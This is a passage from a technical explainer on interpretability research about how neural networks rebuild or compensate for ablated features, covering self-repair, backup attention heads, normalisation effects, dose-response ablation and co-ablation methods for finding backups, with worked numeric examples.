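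This may also explain why deleting a feature from an early layer does little harm. In *LEACE*, erasing part of speech from a single layer of BERT changed the model's word predictions only mildly when that layer came before layer 8.

Looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, make the rebuilding easier to observe. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports experiments on two of them. One is Ouro, which runs its 48 layers four times. The researchers removed the direction of a concept that Ouro needed to answer a question. When they removed it only in the second loop, all 42 previously correct answers stayed correct, but when they removed it in the second, third and fourth loops, 71% did. The later loops had evidently rebuilt the concept when it was removed only in the second.

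The removed information could not be fully rebuilt. When the researchers removed ten directions in the second loop, only 6 of the 42 answers stayed correct, while removing the directions of ten random words left 87% to 97% correct across the models tested. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect. The researchers chose the ten directions to reconstruct as much of each representation as possible, so removing them probably changed the representations much more than removing the random words' directions did.

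The other model, Huginn, receives its encoded input again in each of 16 rounds. It usually has the answer to a simple question by the second or third round, and the answer stays readable until the end because Huginn recomputes it from the input in every round. When the researchers blocked the input from the eighth round on, the answer's median rank among all possible tokens went from 11 to 2,749 within one round and was soon at chance. When they instead replaced the input with that of a different question, the final output switched to the new question's answer in all 30 configurations, even when they made the change in round 12. An ablation in one round would therefore leave the answer intact even though Huginn has no stored copy.

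### Cutting at all 80 layers

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removed a direction at every layer to stop later layers from rewriting it. Llama 3.3 70B asked the user a question instead of answering on 42 of 100 mildly awkward requests, such as one for a message with an unkind premise. Jalal-Kamali computed the difference of means at layer 40 from half of the requests, projected it out at all 80 layers on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure.

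| | No ablation | Direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 21 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Second split | 23 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

In the first split, 14 requests stopped producing a question and 2 started to; in the second, 18 stopped and none started. So the model relies on this direction, but some requests still produce a question without it.

Some of the remaining accuracy could be due to an imprecise estimate of the direction. The directions from the two halves have a cosine of 0.82. If both are noisy estimates of one true direction, with independent errors of equal size, each has a cosine of √0.82 ≈ 0.91 with the true direction. Projecting out either estimate then leaves √(1 − 0.82) ≈ 42% of the true direction's length. The direction from layer 40 may fit other layers even less well.

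The model's questions may also depend on other information. Jalal-Kamali trained a probe on a much smaller Llama model that had written none of the replies, and the probe still predicted which requests had led to a question with a balanced accuracy of 0.72 (0.5 is chance). The probe on the 70B model reached 0.87. Some requests are unclear, and a model could respond to that without using the deleted direction. Every ablation covered all 80 layers, so the experiment can't show how much of the behaviour would have remained if the direction had been ablated at only one layer.

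Tigges and colleagues went further and removed the sentiment direction at every layer and every token. Accuracy on film reviews that the model had originally classified correctly fell from 100% to 62%, while removing random directions changed it by less than one point. The remaining 12 points above chance could come from any source that the more thorough ablation doesn't rule out, including words that reveal a reviewer's opinion in some other way.

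### How training changes redundancy

Whether a second copy exists depends partly on how the network was trained. In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, Ye and Cui (2026) reserved 16 of the 3,072 activations in the language model Phi-3-Mini as flags for five topics. During training, they first inserted the correct flags themselves, then stopped and penalised the model for getting the flags wrong. This procedure did not require the model to use the flags or to drop its own representations of the topics.

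They then trained probes on the other 3,056 activations and compared them with probes on all the activations of the original model.

| Topic | Change (points) | Original model (%) | Outside the reserved activations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | −18.1 | 77.8 | 59.7 |
| Dogs | −10.3 | 70.2 | 59.9 |
| Animals | −9.8 | 82.0 | 72.2 |
| Food | −9.4 | 84.0 | 74.6 |
| Programming | −4.3 | 97.5 | 93.2 |
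| Finance (no flag) | −1.6 | 87.0 | 85.4 |

Accuracy at reading the five topics from outside the flags fell by 4 to 18 points, compared with less than 2 points for a topic without a flag. The model also came to use the flags. With the "animals" flag forced on and the "dogs" flag forced off, it answered a request for a funny story with one about an owl and a squirrel.

Ye and Cui argue that keeping a second copy wastes space once a reliable one is available. The results fit this explanation but don't test it directly. The erosion was also far from complete, as programming shows. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) also trains concepts into chosen dimensions and then removes those dimensions. It likewise expects each concept to leave a detectable trace on the others.

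Training can also encode two concepts differently in the same network. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) reports that switching off 23 neurons associated with Van Gogh removed his style from the images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5. Switching off the 14 neurons associated with dogs did not stop the model from drawing dogs, which the paper attributes to information spread across the whole network. A successful ablation of one feature therefore doesn't show that the method works for another.

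### A worked diagnosis

All the numbers in this example are invented. A retinal network with 12 layers detects glaucoma with an AUC of 0.96. Researchers erase age from every token at layer 6, and the AUC falls to 0.88. Erasing shuffled ages instead lowers the AUC by less than 0.005.

The drop rules out generic damage, so the classifier was using something in the erased directions, either age or signs of glaucoma that overlap with it. The drop is larger than it looks because the classifier started near the maximum score. If the scores are Gaussian, d'² falls by more than half, from 6.1 to 2.8. All six sources could still explain the remaining 0.88.

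The researchers next train new probes for age at layer 6 and test them on new patients. Linear probes and small nonlinear ones all get an AUC of 0.50 at every token. This rules out incomplete removal and second copies within the layer, in any form these probes can detect. It doesn't show that the network has permanently lost age, since one of Jiang's networks performed normally even though a new probe was close to chance.

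Two layers later, a new probe recovers age with an AUC of 0.85. The network has rebuilt age from traces that the probes at layer 6 couldn't use, perhaps from several features of the blood vessels that reveal age only in combination. The single ablation therefore didn't keep age from the rest of the network. But the classifier may not use the rebuilt age, so independent evidence could still account for the whole 0.88.

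The researchers therefore erase age at every layer, fitting each eraser after the earlier ones are in place. The AUC falls to 0.71. Erasing shuffled ages at every layer gives 0.94, so the extra erasures do little damage in general. The earlier AUC of 0.88 must have depended partly on something that the later erasers removed. This was most likely age information that later layers had rebuilt, though the erasers may also have removed more of the signs of glaucoma that vary with age. If so, erasing age separately within each diagnosis should cause a smaller fall.

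The final accuracy of 0.71 could come from independent evidence such as disc damage. It could also come from age in a nonlinear form that none of the erasers removes, or from age that an attention head rebuilds and the MLP uses within the same layer, before the next eraser acts. Independent evidence alone might support an accuracy above 0.71, because the erasers may have damaged some of that evidence.

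Comparing patients of the same age would narrow this down. If the remaining AUC among them is 0.5, the network is still using age in some form. If it is about 0.71, evidence other than age can explain all the remaining performance. The comparison would not show whether the intact network gave that evidence the same weight, or whether later components gave it more weight after age was removed.

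## Later components that compensate for the loss

When researchers delete part of a representation inside a running network, every later component receives a changed input and may change its output. These changes can offset some of the damage, which researchers call *self-repair*. The drop in AUC then understates how much the deleted part was contributing. To measure self-repair, researchers compare how much a component directly adds to the score with how much the score drops when they remove that component.

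### Direct and total effects

The residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs. Ignoring normalisation for now, a linear readout's score is therefore also a sum, with one term for each component, called the component's *direct effect*. If an attention head adds (2, 1) to the stream and the readout's weights are (0.2, 0.1), the head's direct effect is 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.5.

The *total effect* is the change in the score when researchers ablate the head and let all later components respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as the gap between two changes:

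self-repair = Δlogit − Δdirect effect

A *logit* is the raw score a model gives to one possible answer before converting the scores to probabilities. If the ablation removes the head's direct effect of 0.5 on the logit but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The formula gives a net figure. Suppose a later layer normally uses the head's output to produce another 0.4 of evidence, which is lost when the head is ablated, while a backup head contributes 0.4 more than before. The logit then falls by 0.5 and the formula gives zero, although the backup head has repaired 0.4. If the head's direct effect was positive, a negative result means that the later components contributed less in total than before, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage.

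Self-repair can also restore a logit without restoring the AUC. If later components raise every patient's score equally, the ranking stays the same, so the AUC recovers only if they raise sick patients' scores more than healthy patients'. The language-model experiments below measure logits, so "70% repaired" in one of them doesn't mean that 70% of an AUC drop would disappear.

### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

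*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "Anna and Ben were talking, and Ben gave a book to". Some attention heads detect the repeated name, others direct attention away from it, and *name mover heads* copy the remaining name to the output. When the researchers ablated the name movers, *backup* heads that don't normally copy the name began to do so. The researchers also found heads that lower the right name's score, and speculate that this hedging limits the penalty for confident mistakes.

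A year later, *The Hydra Effect* reported self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. The researchers gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as the start of a sentence about which sport an athlete plays, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In one example, ablating layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more to the right answer. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

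The 2022 paper suggested that GPT-2's backups came from *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it, although dropout may still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2. It is still unclear why a model would learn to compensate for damage that never occurs in normal use. *The Hydra Effect* conjectures that training itself sometimes breaks a component, which would favour networks that keep working when this happens.

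Rushing and Nanda then ablated single heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text instead of one narrow task. They found self-repair in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, mostly for heads in later layers. On average, the components after the ablated head made up for part of its direct effect, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. It ranged from almost none of the effect to more than all of it, in which case the model did better without the head. They concluded that no single clean mechanism was likely to explain self-repair.

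### Three mechanisms with the same score

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.3. Self-repair is 0.7, and at least three mechanisms could produce it:

| Response to the ablation | Logit before | Logit after | Source of the remaining logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a backup head writes more | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0.7 = 0.7 | the backup |
| a later layer erases less | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 0 + 0 = 0 | none |
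| normalisation enlarges the rest | 1 + 9 = 10 | 9 × 1.078 = 9.7 | other evidence |

Only the backup replaces the lost information. In the second row, a later layer cancels most of the head's output even in the intact network, so the head's net contribution is only 0.3. The small total effect is then accurate, and the direct effect overstates the head's importance. A researcher who finds a self-repair of 0.7 therefore can't conclude that the network has a second source for the information the head supplied.

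Rushing and Nanda suggest that backup heads activate when their input lacks a signal that a task is already done. In their account, an early head's output both performs the task and provides that signal, so ablating the head removes both. As evidence, they found a head in GPT-2 Medium that contributed less when they added its own output to its input. In the name task, the backup heads started copying names when given the stream that the name movers normally receive. But some basic heads, such as those that find the previous token, don't seem to have backups.

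Rushing and Nanda found more direct evidence for reduced erasure when they ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M. On the tokens where that layer compensated most, the *neuron* (a single unit of the MLP layer) that contributed most to the compensation had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and lowered it less after the ablation. In Llama-7B, the top neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases, although the layer has 11,008 neurons. But the neurons responsible varied with the text, and in Pythia-160M no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens. A list of compensating neurons from one dataset may therefore be of little use on another.

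Reduced erasure also explains much of the Hydra effect. In the Chinchilla model, self-repair followed the ablated layer's direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the self-repair there came from MLP layers erasing less, and hardly any came from other components taking over the ablated layer's role.

### How normalisation enlarges what remains

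Normalisation can offset a loss even if no later head or MLP layer responds at all. Let r be the final residual stream, L the readout's direction for the right answer, and S the size of the stream, by which the normalisation step divides:

logit = (r·L) / S

An ablation changes the head's output by ΔH and the size of the stream to S′. The new logit is

logit′ = (r + ΔH)·L / S′ = (S/S′) × (r·L/S + ΔH·L/S)

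The first term in the brackets is the old logit, and the second is the change in the head's direct effect, measured at the old size. Subtracting the old logit gives the formula that Rushing and Nanda derive:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × Δdirect effect

If the stream shrinks, S/S′ is greater than 1 and the first term scales up the whole original logit. With a logit of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so normalisation compensates for 0.19. A 2% change in size offsets more than a third of the head's direct effect because it acts on the whole logit, which is 20 times as large as that effect.

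Zeroing a head shrinks the stream when the head's output points roughly the same way as the rest of the stream, which is common when several components favour the same answer. In extreme cases, the answer's logit can rise even though the head supported that answer. Suppose the readout uses only the first number of the stream (3, 4), which normalisation turns into 0.6. The head contributed (1, 2) of that stream, so its direct effect is 1/5 = 0.2. Zeroing it leaves (2, 2), with length 2.83, and the first number rises to 0.71 after normalisation.

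Rushing and Nanda saw this in Pythia-160M, for a last-layer head with no head or MLP layer after it. Zeroing the head raised the logit on some tokens where it had been helping. For another head, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The residual stream shrank on 91% of these tokens when they resampled the head's output, on 99% when they replaced it with its mean, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalisation factor during the ablation.

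This kind of repair affects the AUC much less. The new logit is the remaining evidence multiplied by S/S′, so it changes the ranking only if that ratio varies between patients. For example, a sick patient with remaining evidence of 2.0 and a ratio of 1.1 scores 2.2, and moves above a healthy patient with remaining evidence of 2.1 and a ratio of 1.

### Ablation as a dose

All of these studies compared a network before and after a deletion. Two measurements can't show whether a later component switches on when an earlier one fails or always responds in proportion to the earlier one's activation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore changed a component's activation in small steps.

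Four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters classified statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the claimed fact. In each model, much of the verdict depended on one or two MLP neurons, the *core*. Replacing their activations with those from the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the margin between the right answer and the wrong one.

The researchers describe any change to a core neuron as a dose λ:

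activation = midpoint + λ × (own value − midpoint)

The midpoint is the average of the neuron's values on the two partner statements. If those values are 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, the midpoint is 4.

| Activation set to | Dose for the true statement | Dose for the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| its own value | +1 | +1 |
| the midpoint, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| the partner's value | −1 | −1 |
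| zero | −2 | +2 |

Zero ablation removes the difference between the two statements, as intended, but it also pushes both further towards "false" than either real value in this pair. Mean ablation can overshoot too. If a different pair has values of 5.5 and 5 and the dataset's mean is 4, the dose for the true statement is (4 − 5.25) / 0.25 = −5. In the experiments, mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1. Resampling from a balanced set of statements is equally likely to give a dose near +1 or near −1, depending on whether the sampled statement is true or false.

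Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each of 81 directions in later parts of the networks contributed to the right verdict at each dose. Most of these directions were single neurons. To measure a contribution, the researchers swapped in the direction's value from the partner statement and recorded how far the margin fell. They fitted a straight line to the results:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the direction contributes when the core favours neither answer, and the slope γ is how much that contribution changes with the core's support for the verdict. If γ is negative, the direction contributes less the more strongly the core supports the verdict, and the researchers call it a *counterweight*. If γ is positive, the direction passes on the core's signal, and they call it a *relay*.

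One neuron in the last layer of Mistral-7B has an "own" value of −0.39 and a slope of −0.40. In the intact model it contributes −0.39 − 0.40 = −0.79, which counts against the right verdict. It contributes −0.39 at a dose of 0 and about zero at −1. On the straight-line account, the neuron responds to the core in the same way throughout, and weakening the core reduces its opposition to the right verdict. Someone who measured the neuron only before and after a deletion would see its contribution rise by 0.40 and might conclude instead that it had started to compensate.

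Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that apparent self-repair is the release of opposition that already exists in the intact model. They could also use the model's weights to predict how the directions would rank by slope size, based on how closely each direction's input weights align with the core's output, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. This supports a fixed connection, although the same alignment tracked the directions' ordinary contributions about equally well.

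### How far the dose account reaches

The 68 directions are those whose contribution changes with the dose, whether or not the change is linear. After fitting straight lines, the researchers tested them at doses of +0.5 and −0.5. The median error was 9% of a direction's range, which is good evidence against a sudden switch in most cases. But curves fitted the same points better, so the linear law is an approximation. It also holds only for doses between −1 and +1. Responses level off beyond that range, and many ordinary ablations fall outside it.

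A negative slope also doesn't require any opposition in the intact model. Another Mistral neuron has an "own" value of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093, so it contributes almost nothing when the core is intact and 0.095 when the core is neutral, as a backup would. Ahmad and colleagues would describe this neuron as supporting the verdict through other routes and opposing the core by the same amount. The measurements fit that description and a gradually strengthening backup equally well. The remaining AUC is the same under either description, because after the ablation the neuron supplies evidence that it didn't supply on balance before.

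The same test on the name task in GPT-2 small used two name movers as the core. Seven of the ten heads in later layers followed the law, all with negative slopes, and five of the seven were known backup heads. The backups' slopes ranged from −0.02 to −0.13, while a head that suppresses the predicted name had a slope of −0.89. Most of the response to the core came from weaker suppression of the name rather than from the backups.

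At first, one of the other three heads had a curved response. When the researchers moved the −0.89 head together with the core, the response became linear and its slope steepened from −0.07 to −0.27. One compensating head had been masking most of another's response, which is a reason to remove components together as well as one at a time.

The evidence for this account comes mainly from one true-or-false task, measured at a single token. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for the rest of the network. They acknowledge that their results don't rule out a component that is unconnected to the core in the intact model and activates only after an ablation.

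### Is normalisation 30% of the effect or 4.5%?

Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to normalisation, while Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% to it. The two studies measured different things, so these figures don't necessarily conflict.

| | Rushing and Nanda | Ahmad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | replace a head's output with its output on unrelated text | move the core towards its value on the opposite statement, and beyond |
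| What normalisation rescales | the whole logit | one later neuron's contribution |
| What they divide by | the ablated head's direct effect | the change in that neuron's contribution |
| Cases | the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect is largest | 50 pairs of statements in each of three models |
| Result | about 30% | at most 4.5% |

Both figures could come from the same network, because normalisation can offset much of the loss in the logit while explaining almost none of the change in a single neuron. With a ratio of 1.02, normalisation restores 0.19 of the earlier head's direct effect of 0.5, or 38%. If a later neuron's contribution goes from −1 to +1 in the same ablation, normalisation alone would have moved it from −1 to −1.02, which is 1% of the observed change and in the wrong direction.

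The interventions also differ because a deletion usually shrinks the stream, while a swap inserts a new value that may enlarge it. In Qwen, one of the three models, the largest swap enlarged the stream so much that normalisation shrank the contributions by 11% on true statements. Ahmad and colleagues state that their limit doesn't carry over to deletions.

The 30% is a share of the head's direct effect, not of the total repair. Rushing and Nanda clipped each token's share to between 0% and 100% because the raw values were often extreme. If normalisation more than made up for the loss on three tokens in ten and did nothing on the rest, the clipped average would be 30%. They treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise estimate.

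### Classifiers that recover layer by layer

*Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) looked for self-repair in six transformers that classify tabular data, and measured it by AUC on 49 two-class tasks. Each model takes in labelled rows, such as patients with known diagnoses, together with new rows, and predicts the missing labels without further training.

The researchers trained a separate readout for every layer of the intact models. They then skipped one layer at a time and used these readouts to compute the AUC after each later layer. They counted a drop in AUC followed by a recovery as self-repair. The models generally recovered from losing a middle or late layer, most clearly TabPFN(v2). Most models didn't recover from losing the first layer.

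This definition is looser than the one based on direct effects, because the AUC can recover even if no later layer changes what it does. Suppose each of 12 layers adds independent evidence with a d' of 1. After n layers, d' is √n. Skipping layer 2 removes one unit of d'² at every later point, but the gap in AUC almost disappears:

| Measured after | Intact AUC | AUC without layer 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
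| layer 3 | 0.890 | 0.841 | 0.049 |
| layer 12 | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.002 |

The gap in AUC between the intact and ablated classifiers closes because AUC approaches its maximum of 1. Every remaining layer adds exactly what it adds without the ablation, although on a graph the closing gap looks like damage followed by repair.

The drop in AUC could also be an artifact of the separate readouts. Each was trained on one layer of the intact model, so it may perform poorly on a representation that has skipped a layer, even if the information is still there. If the next layer returns the representation to its usual form, the AUC recovers although no information was lost. Establishing repair in the stricter sense would require comparing what each later layer contributes with and without the skipped layer.

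Balef and colleagues have other evidence that the layers overlap in function. They trained a small model with a single layer that runs six times in a row. It did about as well as a similar model with six different layers, and clearly better than the same layer run only once. If later layers in the larger models also repeat the same kind of refinement, they could make some of the refinements that a skipped layer would have made. They would then compensate for the loss by improving whatever representation they receive, without any special response to damage.

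## Removing two parts together to find a backup

When two parts of a network can stand in for each other, deleting only one may change nothing. Suppose a glaucoma classifier has two paths, A and B. Each outputs 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one, and the final score is 1 if A or B is 1.

| Deleted | Score, sick patient | Score, healthy patient | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
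| A | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

A researcher who deletes one path at a time would conclude that the classifier uses neither, although it has no other source of information.

Philosophers have long struggled with cases like this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains, David Lewis started from the idea that an effect would not have happened without its cause. In *overdetermination*, several assassins shoot a victim at the same moment, and any one of the shots would have killed him. In *preemption*, one assassin shoots and kills the victim, while a second, who has also taken aim, holds back when he sees her pull the trigger. If she had not fired, the second assassin would have killed the victim instead.

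The two-path classifier could be an example of either. For values of 0 and 1, "A or B" is the same as

score = A + (1 − A) × B

Both paths may raise the score, which is capped at 1 (overdetermination), or A may switch B off through the factor 1 − A (preemption). The deletions give the same results in both cases, so researchers have to check whether B adds anything to the score while A is active.

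*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) classes GPT-2 small's backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. At the time, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Parallel components usually add to each other's effects, so deleting any one of them does some damage. The two copies that Tigges and colleagues found, one before the comma and one at it, behave this way.

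Mueller also suggests that ordinary ablation finds the preempting component and misses only its backup. This is true if the backup makes up for only part of the loss. If the backup makes up for all of it, as in the table, deleting either component alone changes nothing, so ordinary ablation misses both.

Testing every combination is rarely practical. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Mueller also recommends switching on components in cases where they are normally inactive. In the example, turning on either A or B alone in a healthy patient raises the score from 0 to 1. Varied data also helps. A neuron that detects geographical terms and one that detects political terms may both help a network predict country names, and they look interchangeable on texts that contain both kinds of term.

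### The joint drop minus the single drops

The usual measure of how much two parts depend on each other is their *interaction*:

interaction = joint drop − (drop from deleting A + drop from deleting B)

For the two-path classifier, the interaction is 0.5 − (0 + 0) = 0.5. A positive interaction means that deleting both parts lowers AUC by more than the sum of the drops from deleting each part alone. This can happen even when neither part is a backup for the other.

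In the earlier example of two independent features, each with a d' of 2, deleting either one lowers the AUC of 0.977 by 0.056, and deleting both lowers it by 0.477, to chance. The interaction is 0.477 − 2 × 0.056 = 0.365. It comes from the ceiling on the AUC, as neither feature carries any of the other's information or changes when the other is missing. On the d'² scale, each feature contributes 4 and the two together contribute 8, so the interaction is zero.

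The table shows the same calculation for features whose noise is correlated to different degrees. Each feature has a d' of 2 on its own.

| Correlation | Single AUC drop | Joint AUC drop | Interaction in AUC | Interaction in d'² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.076 | 0.498 | 0.345 | −8 |
| 0 | 0.056 | 0.477 | 0.365 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.027 | 0.449 | 0.394 | 2.7 |
| 1 (identical copies) | 0 | 0.421 | 0.421 | 4 |

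With a correlation of −0.5, the errors of the two features partly cancel when the classifier adds them, so each feature makes the other more useful, which is the opposite of redundancy. The interaction in d'² is negative. The interaction in AUC is positive in every row and barely distinguishes the cases.

An interaction means little until researchers say which scale they used and why effects should add on it. Suppose removing either of two features alone lowers accuracy by the same nonzero amount, and removing both lowers it by more. There is always some way to stretch the scale so that the two single drops add up to the joint drop. No stretching can remove the interaction if both single drops are exactly zero and the joint drop isn't, but in practice no one can know that a drop is exactly zero.

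Interactions also affect experiments that change only one component. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows this for activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value from another input. The measured effect includes a term for how much the component's influence depends on the state of the other components. In GPT-2's name-completion circuit, this term hides some components that matter only under certain conditions and makes others look more important than they are. The paper also finds that trying to remove the term by changing either the estimator or the unit of analysis fails in predictable ways.

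### Dividing the drop between two features

Researchers sometimes want a single number for each feature that adds up to the joint drop. The *Shapley value*, from game theory, provides one by averaging over the possible orders of deletion. With the two independent features, the first deletion costs 0.056 and the second costs the remaining 0.421. Each feature goes first in one order and second in the other, so its share is

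(0.056 + 0.421) / 2 = 0.239

and the two shares add up to 0.477. This is a better summary of how much the AUC depends on each feature than the single drop of 0.056, which would suggest that both are nearly useless.

The share doesn't show why the single drop was small, though. Two identical copies get 0.211 each, which is hard to tell from 0.239. In the two-path classifier, A and B each get 0.25, even if A alone produces the output and B is switched off in every real case. Averaging over the orders hides the contrast that would reveal a backup, so reporting the two drops, 0.056 and 0.421, alongside their average is more informative. Shapley shares also depend on the scale used, and they take a lot of computation for larger groups. An exact calculation for eleven heads needs results for all 2,048 combinations of deletions.

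### Conditional co-ablation

Researchers who already know a set of main components can delete it and look for other components that have become more important. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a score called CoAx. Here, S is the set of main components, u is a candidate backup, and z(X) is the model's logits after deleting X.

effect of u with S present = z(nothing) − z(u)

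effect of u with S deleted = z(S) − z(S and u)

CoAx score = size of the effect with S deleted − size of the effect with S present

The *size* of an effect is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the probability the intact model assigns to each word. If deleting u lowers every logit by 2, the size is zero, because the probabilities don't change. If only two words are possible, each with probability one half, and deleting u lowers one word's logit by x, the size is x²/4.

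| Candidate | Logit change, S present | Logit change, S deleted | CoAx score |
|---|---|---|---|
| nearly dormant backup | 0.2 | 2 | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 |
| component that always matters | 2 | 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| irrelevant component | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Taking the difference between the two logit effects removes the importance that a component already had before S was ablated. This difference is also the interaction defined above, with S treated as one part. Gong and colleagues prove that it equals the sum of all the interactions between u and one or more members of S. Researchers don't have to measure these interactions individually, because two ablations per candidate and one of S alone give the sum. For GPT-2 small, with three heads in S and 141 candidates, that makes 283 ablations.

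CoAx uses logits, so it correctly gives an interaction of zero for a linear readout that adds two independent features. But it also gives zero for a readout that adds two identical copies, because deleting one copy lowers the score by the same amount whether or not the other is present. CoAx therefore detects components whose contribution changes when another is removed, but misses duplicates whose contribution stays the same.

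### Why a dormant backup can look irrelevant

Gong and colleagues prove that some measurements on the intact model can't distinguish a backup from a component that does nothing. Let q be 1 when the main components are present and 0 when they are deleted. A backup b and an irrelevant component n both have an activation of 1, and the logits are

z = base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w

where w is the change in logits that supports the right answer. This is the two-path formula again, and n does not appear in it.

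1. With q = 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so deleting b changes nothing. Deleting n changes nothing either.
2. The derivative of the logits with respect to b is (1 − q) × w = 0, and the derivative with respect to n is also 0. Small changes therefore don't separate the two any better than deletions do.
3. With q = 0, the bracket equals b. Deleting b now removes w, while deleting n still has no effect.

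The two components have the same activation, derivative and single-ablation effect in the intact model, so any score based only on these must rank them equally.

This result doesn't rule out finding a backup in the intact model, because it doesn't cover attention patterns, weights, or correlations between components. Gong and colleagues report that two such measures do well on the name task. Ranking heads by how closely their activity follows that of the name movers finds the known backups with an AUC of 0.93, and ranking them by how much attention they pay to the right name gives an AUC of 0.96.

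### Finding eight known backups

In the main experiment, S was the three name movers in GPT-2 small, and the eight backup heads identified in 2022 were treated as the correct answers. CoAx ranked the heads with an AUC of 0.941. This is the chance that a known backup gets a higher score than one of the other 133 candidates, so it measures the ranking of heads, not the model's performance.

| Method | AUC for finding backups |
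|---|---|
| single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| best gradient method in the intact model | 0.665 |
| size of the effect with S deleted, without subtraction | 0.758 |
| CoAx | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the model before and after the deletion. The best gradient method also reaches an AUC of 0.938 when researchers apply it in both states and subtract the results. Even with a high AUC, many of the top-ranked candidates may not be backups. Only eight of the 141 candidates were backups, and the top eight contained four of them and the top 20 about six. Dividing the two effect sizes instead of subtracting them gave an AUC of 0.984 and put all eight backups in the top 20, but division becomes unstable when the effect in the intact model is close to zero.

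This test is partly circular because the 2022 researchers identified the backups by ablating the name movers, which is also the first step of CoAx. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list without ablating anything, choosing heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little to the answer. CoAx found the five heads on this list with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

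Researchers also tested whether deleting other heads would expose the same backups if the damage was similar. Out of 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the task, and in the size of the change in the output. Deleting these sets gave an average AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than guessing, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how much damage the model has suffered. The set of deleted heads, S, must therefore be reasonably accurate. Adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.74, while deleting a single name mover gave an AUC of 0.94.

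### Checking that the backups do the repair

A head can become more active after a deletion without helping the model. To test for this, Gong and colleagues deleted the name movers and *froze* other heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that those heads couldn't respond. In the assassin story, the equivalent question is whether the victim would have survived if the first gun had jammed and the second assassin hadn't fired.

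Deleting the name movers alone lowers the model's preference for the right name from 2.57 to 2.29. Freezing the eight known backups as well lowers it by another 0.57, while freezing the top eight heads from CoAx lowers it by 0.90. Freezing eight random heads lowers it by 0.27, with large variation. The responses of the chosen heads therefore matter, but the test doesn't single out backups, because freezing eight heads chosen by the gradient method lowers the preference by 1.36 even though none is a known backup.

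Joint deletion shows the dependence between the groups more directly:

| Heads deleted | Sum of the single drops | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| all 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Deleting all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the drops from deleting each one alone, while for random sets of the same size the two are roughly equal. If each group is treated as one part, the interaction is the joint drop minus the two separate drops, or 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. With all eleven heads deleted, the model still keeps about half of its original preference for the right name, so it must have other sources of evidence.

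### Results outside the name task

No other model has an established list of backups, so the remaining evidence is less direct. Gong and colleagues tested how well eight models from the Pythia, GPT-Neo, Gemma, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families continued a repeated sequence of random tokens. They deleted the four heads most involved in this task and ten more chosen by CoAx. The damage was 1.9 to 22.5 times as large as with ten random heads, with a median of about 3.8.

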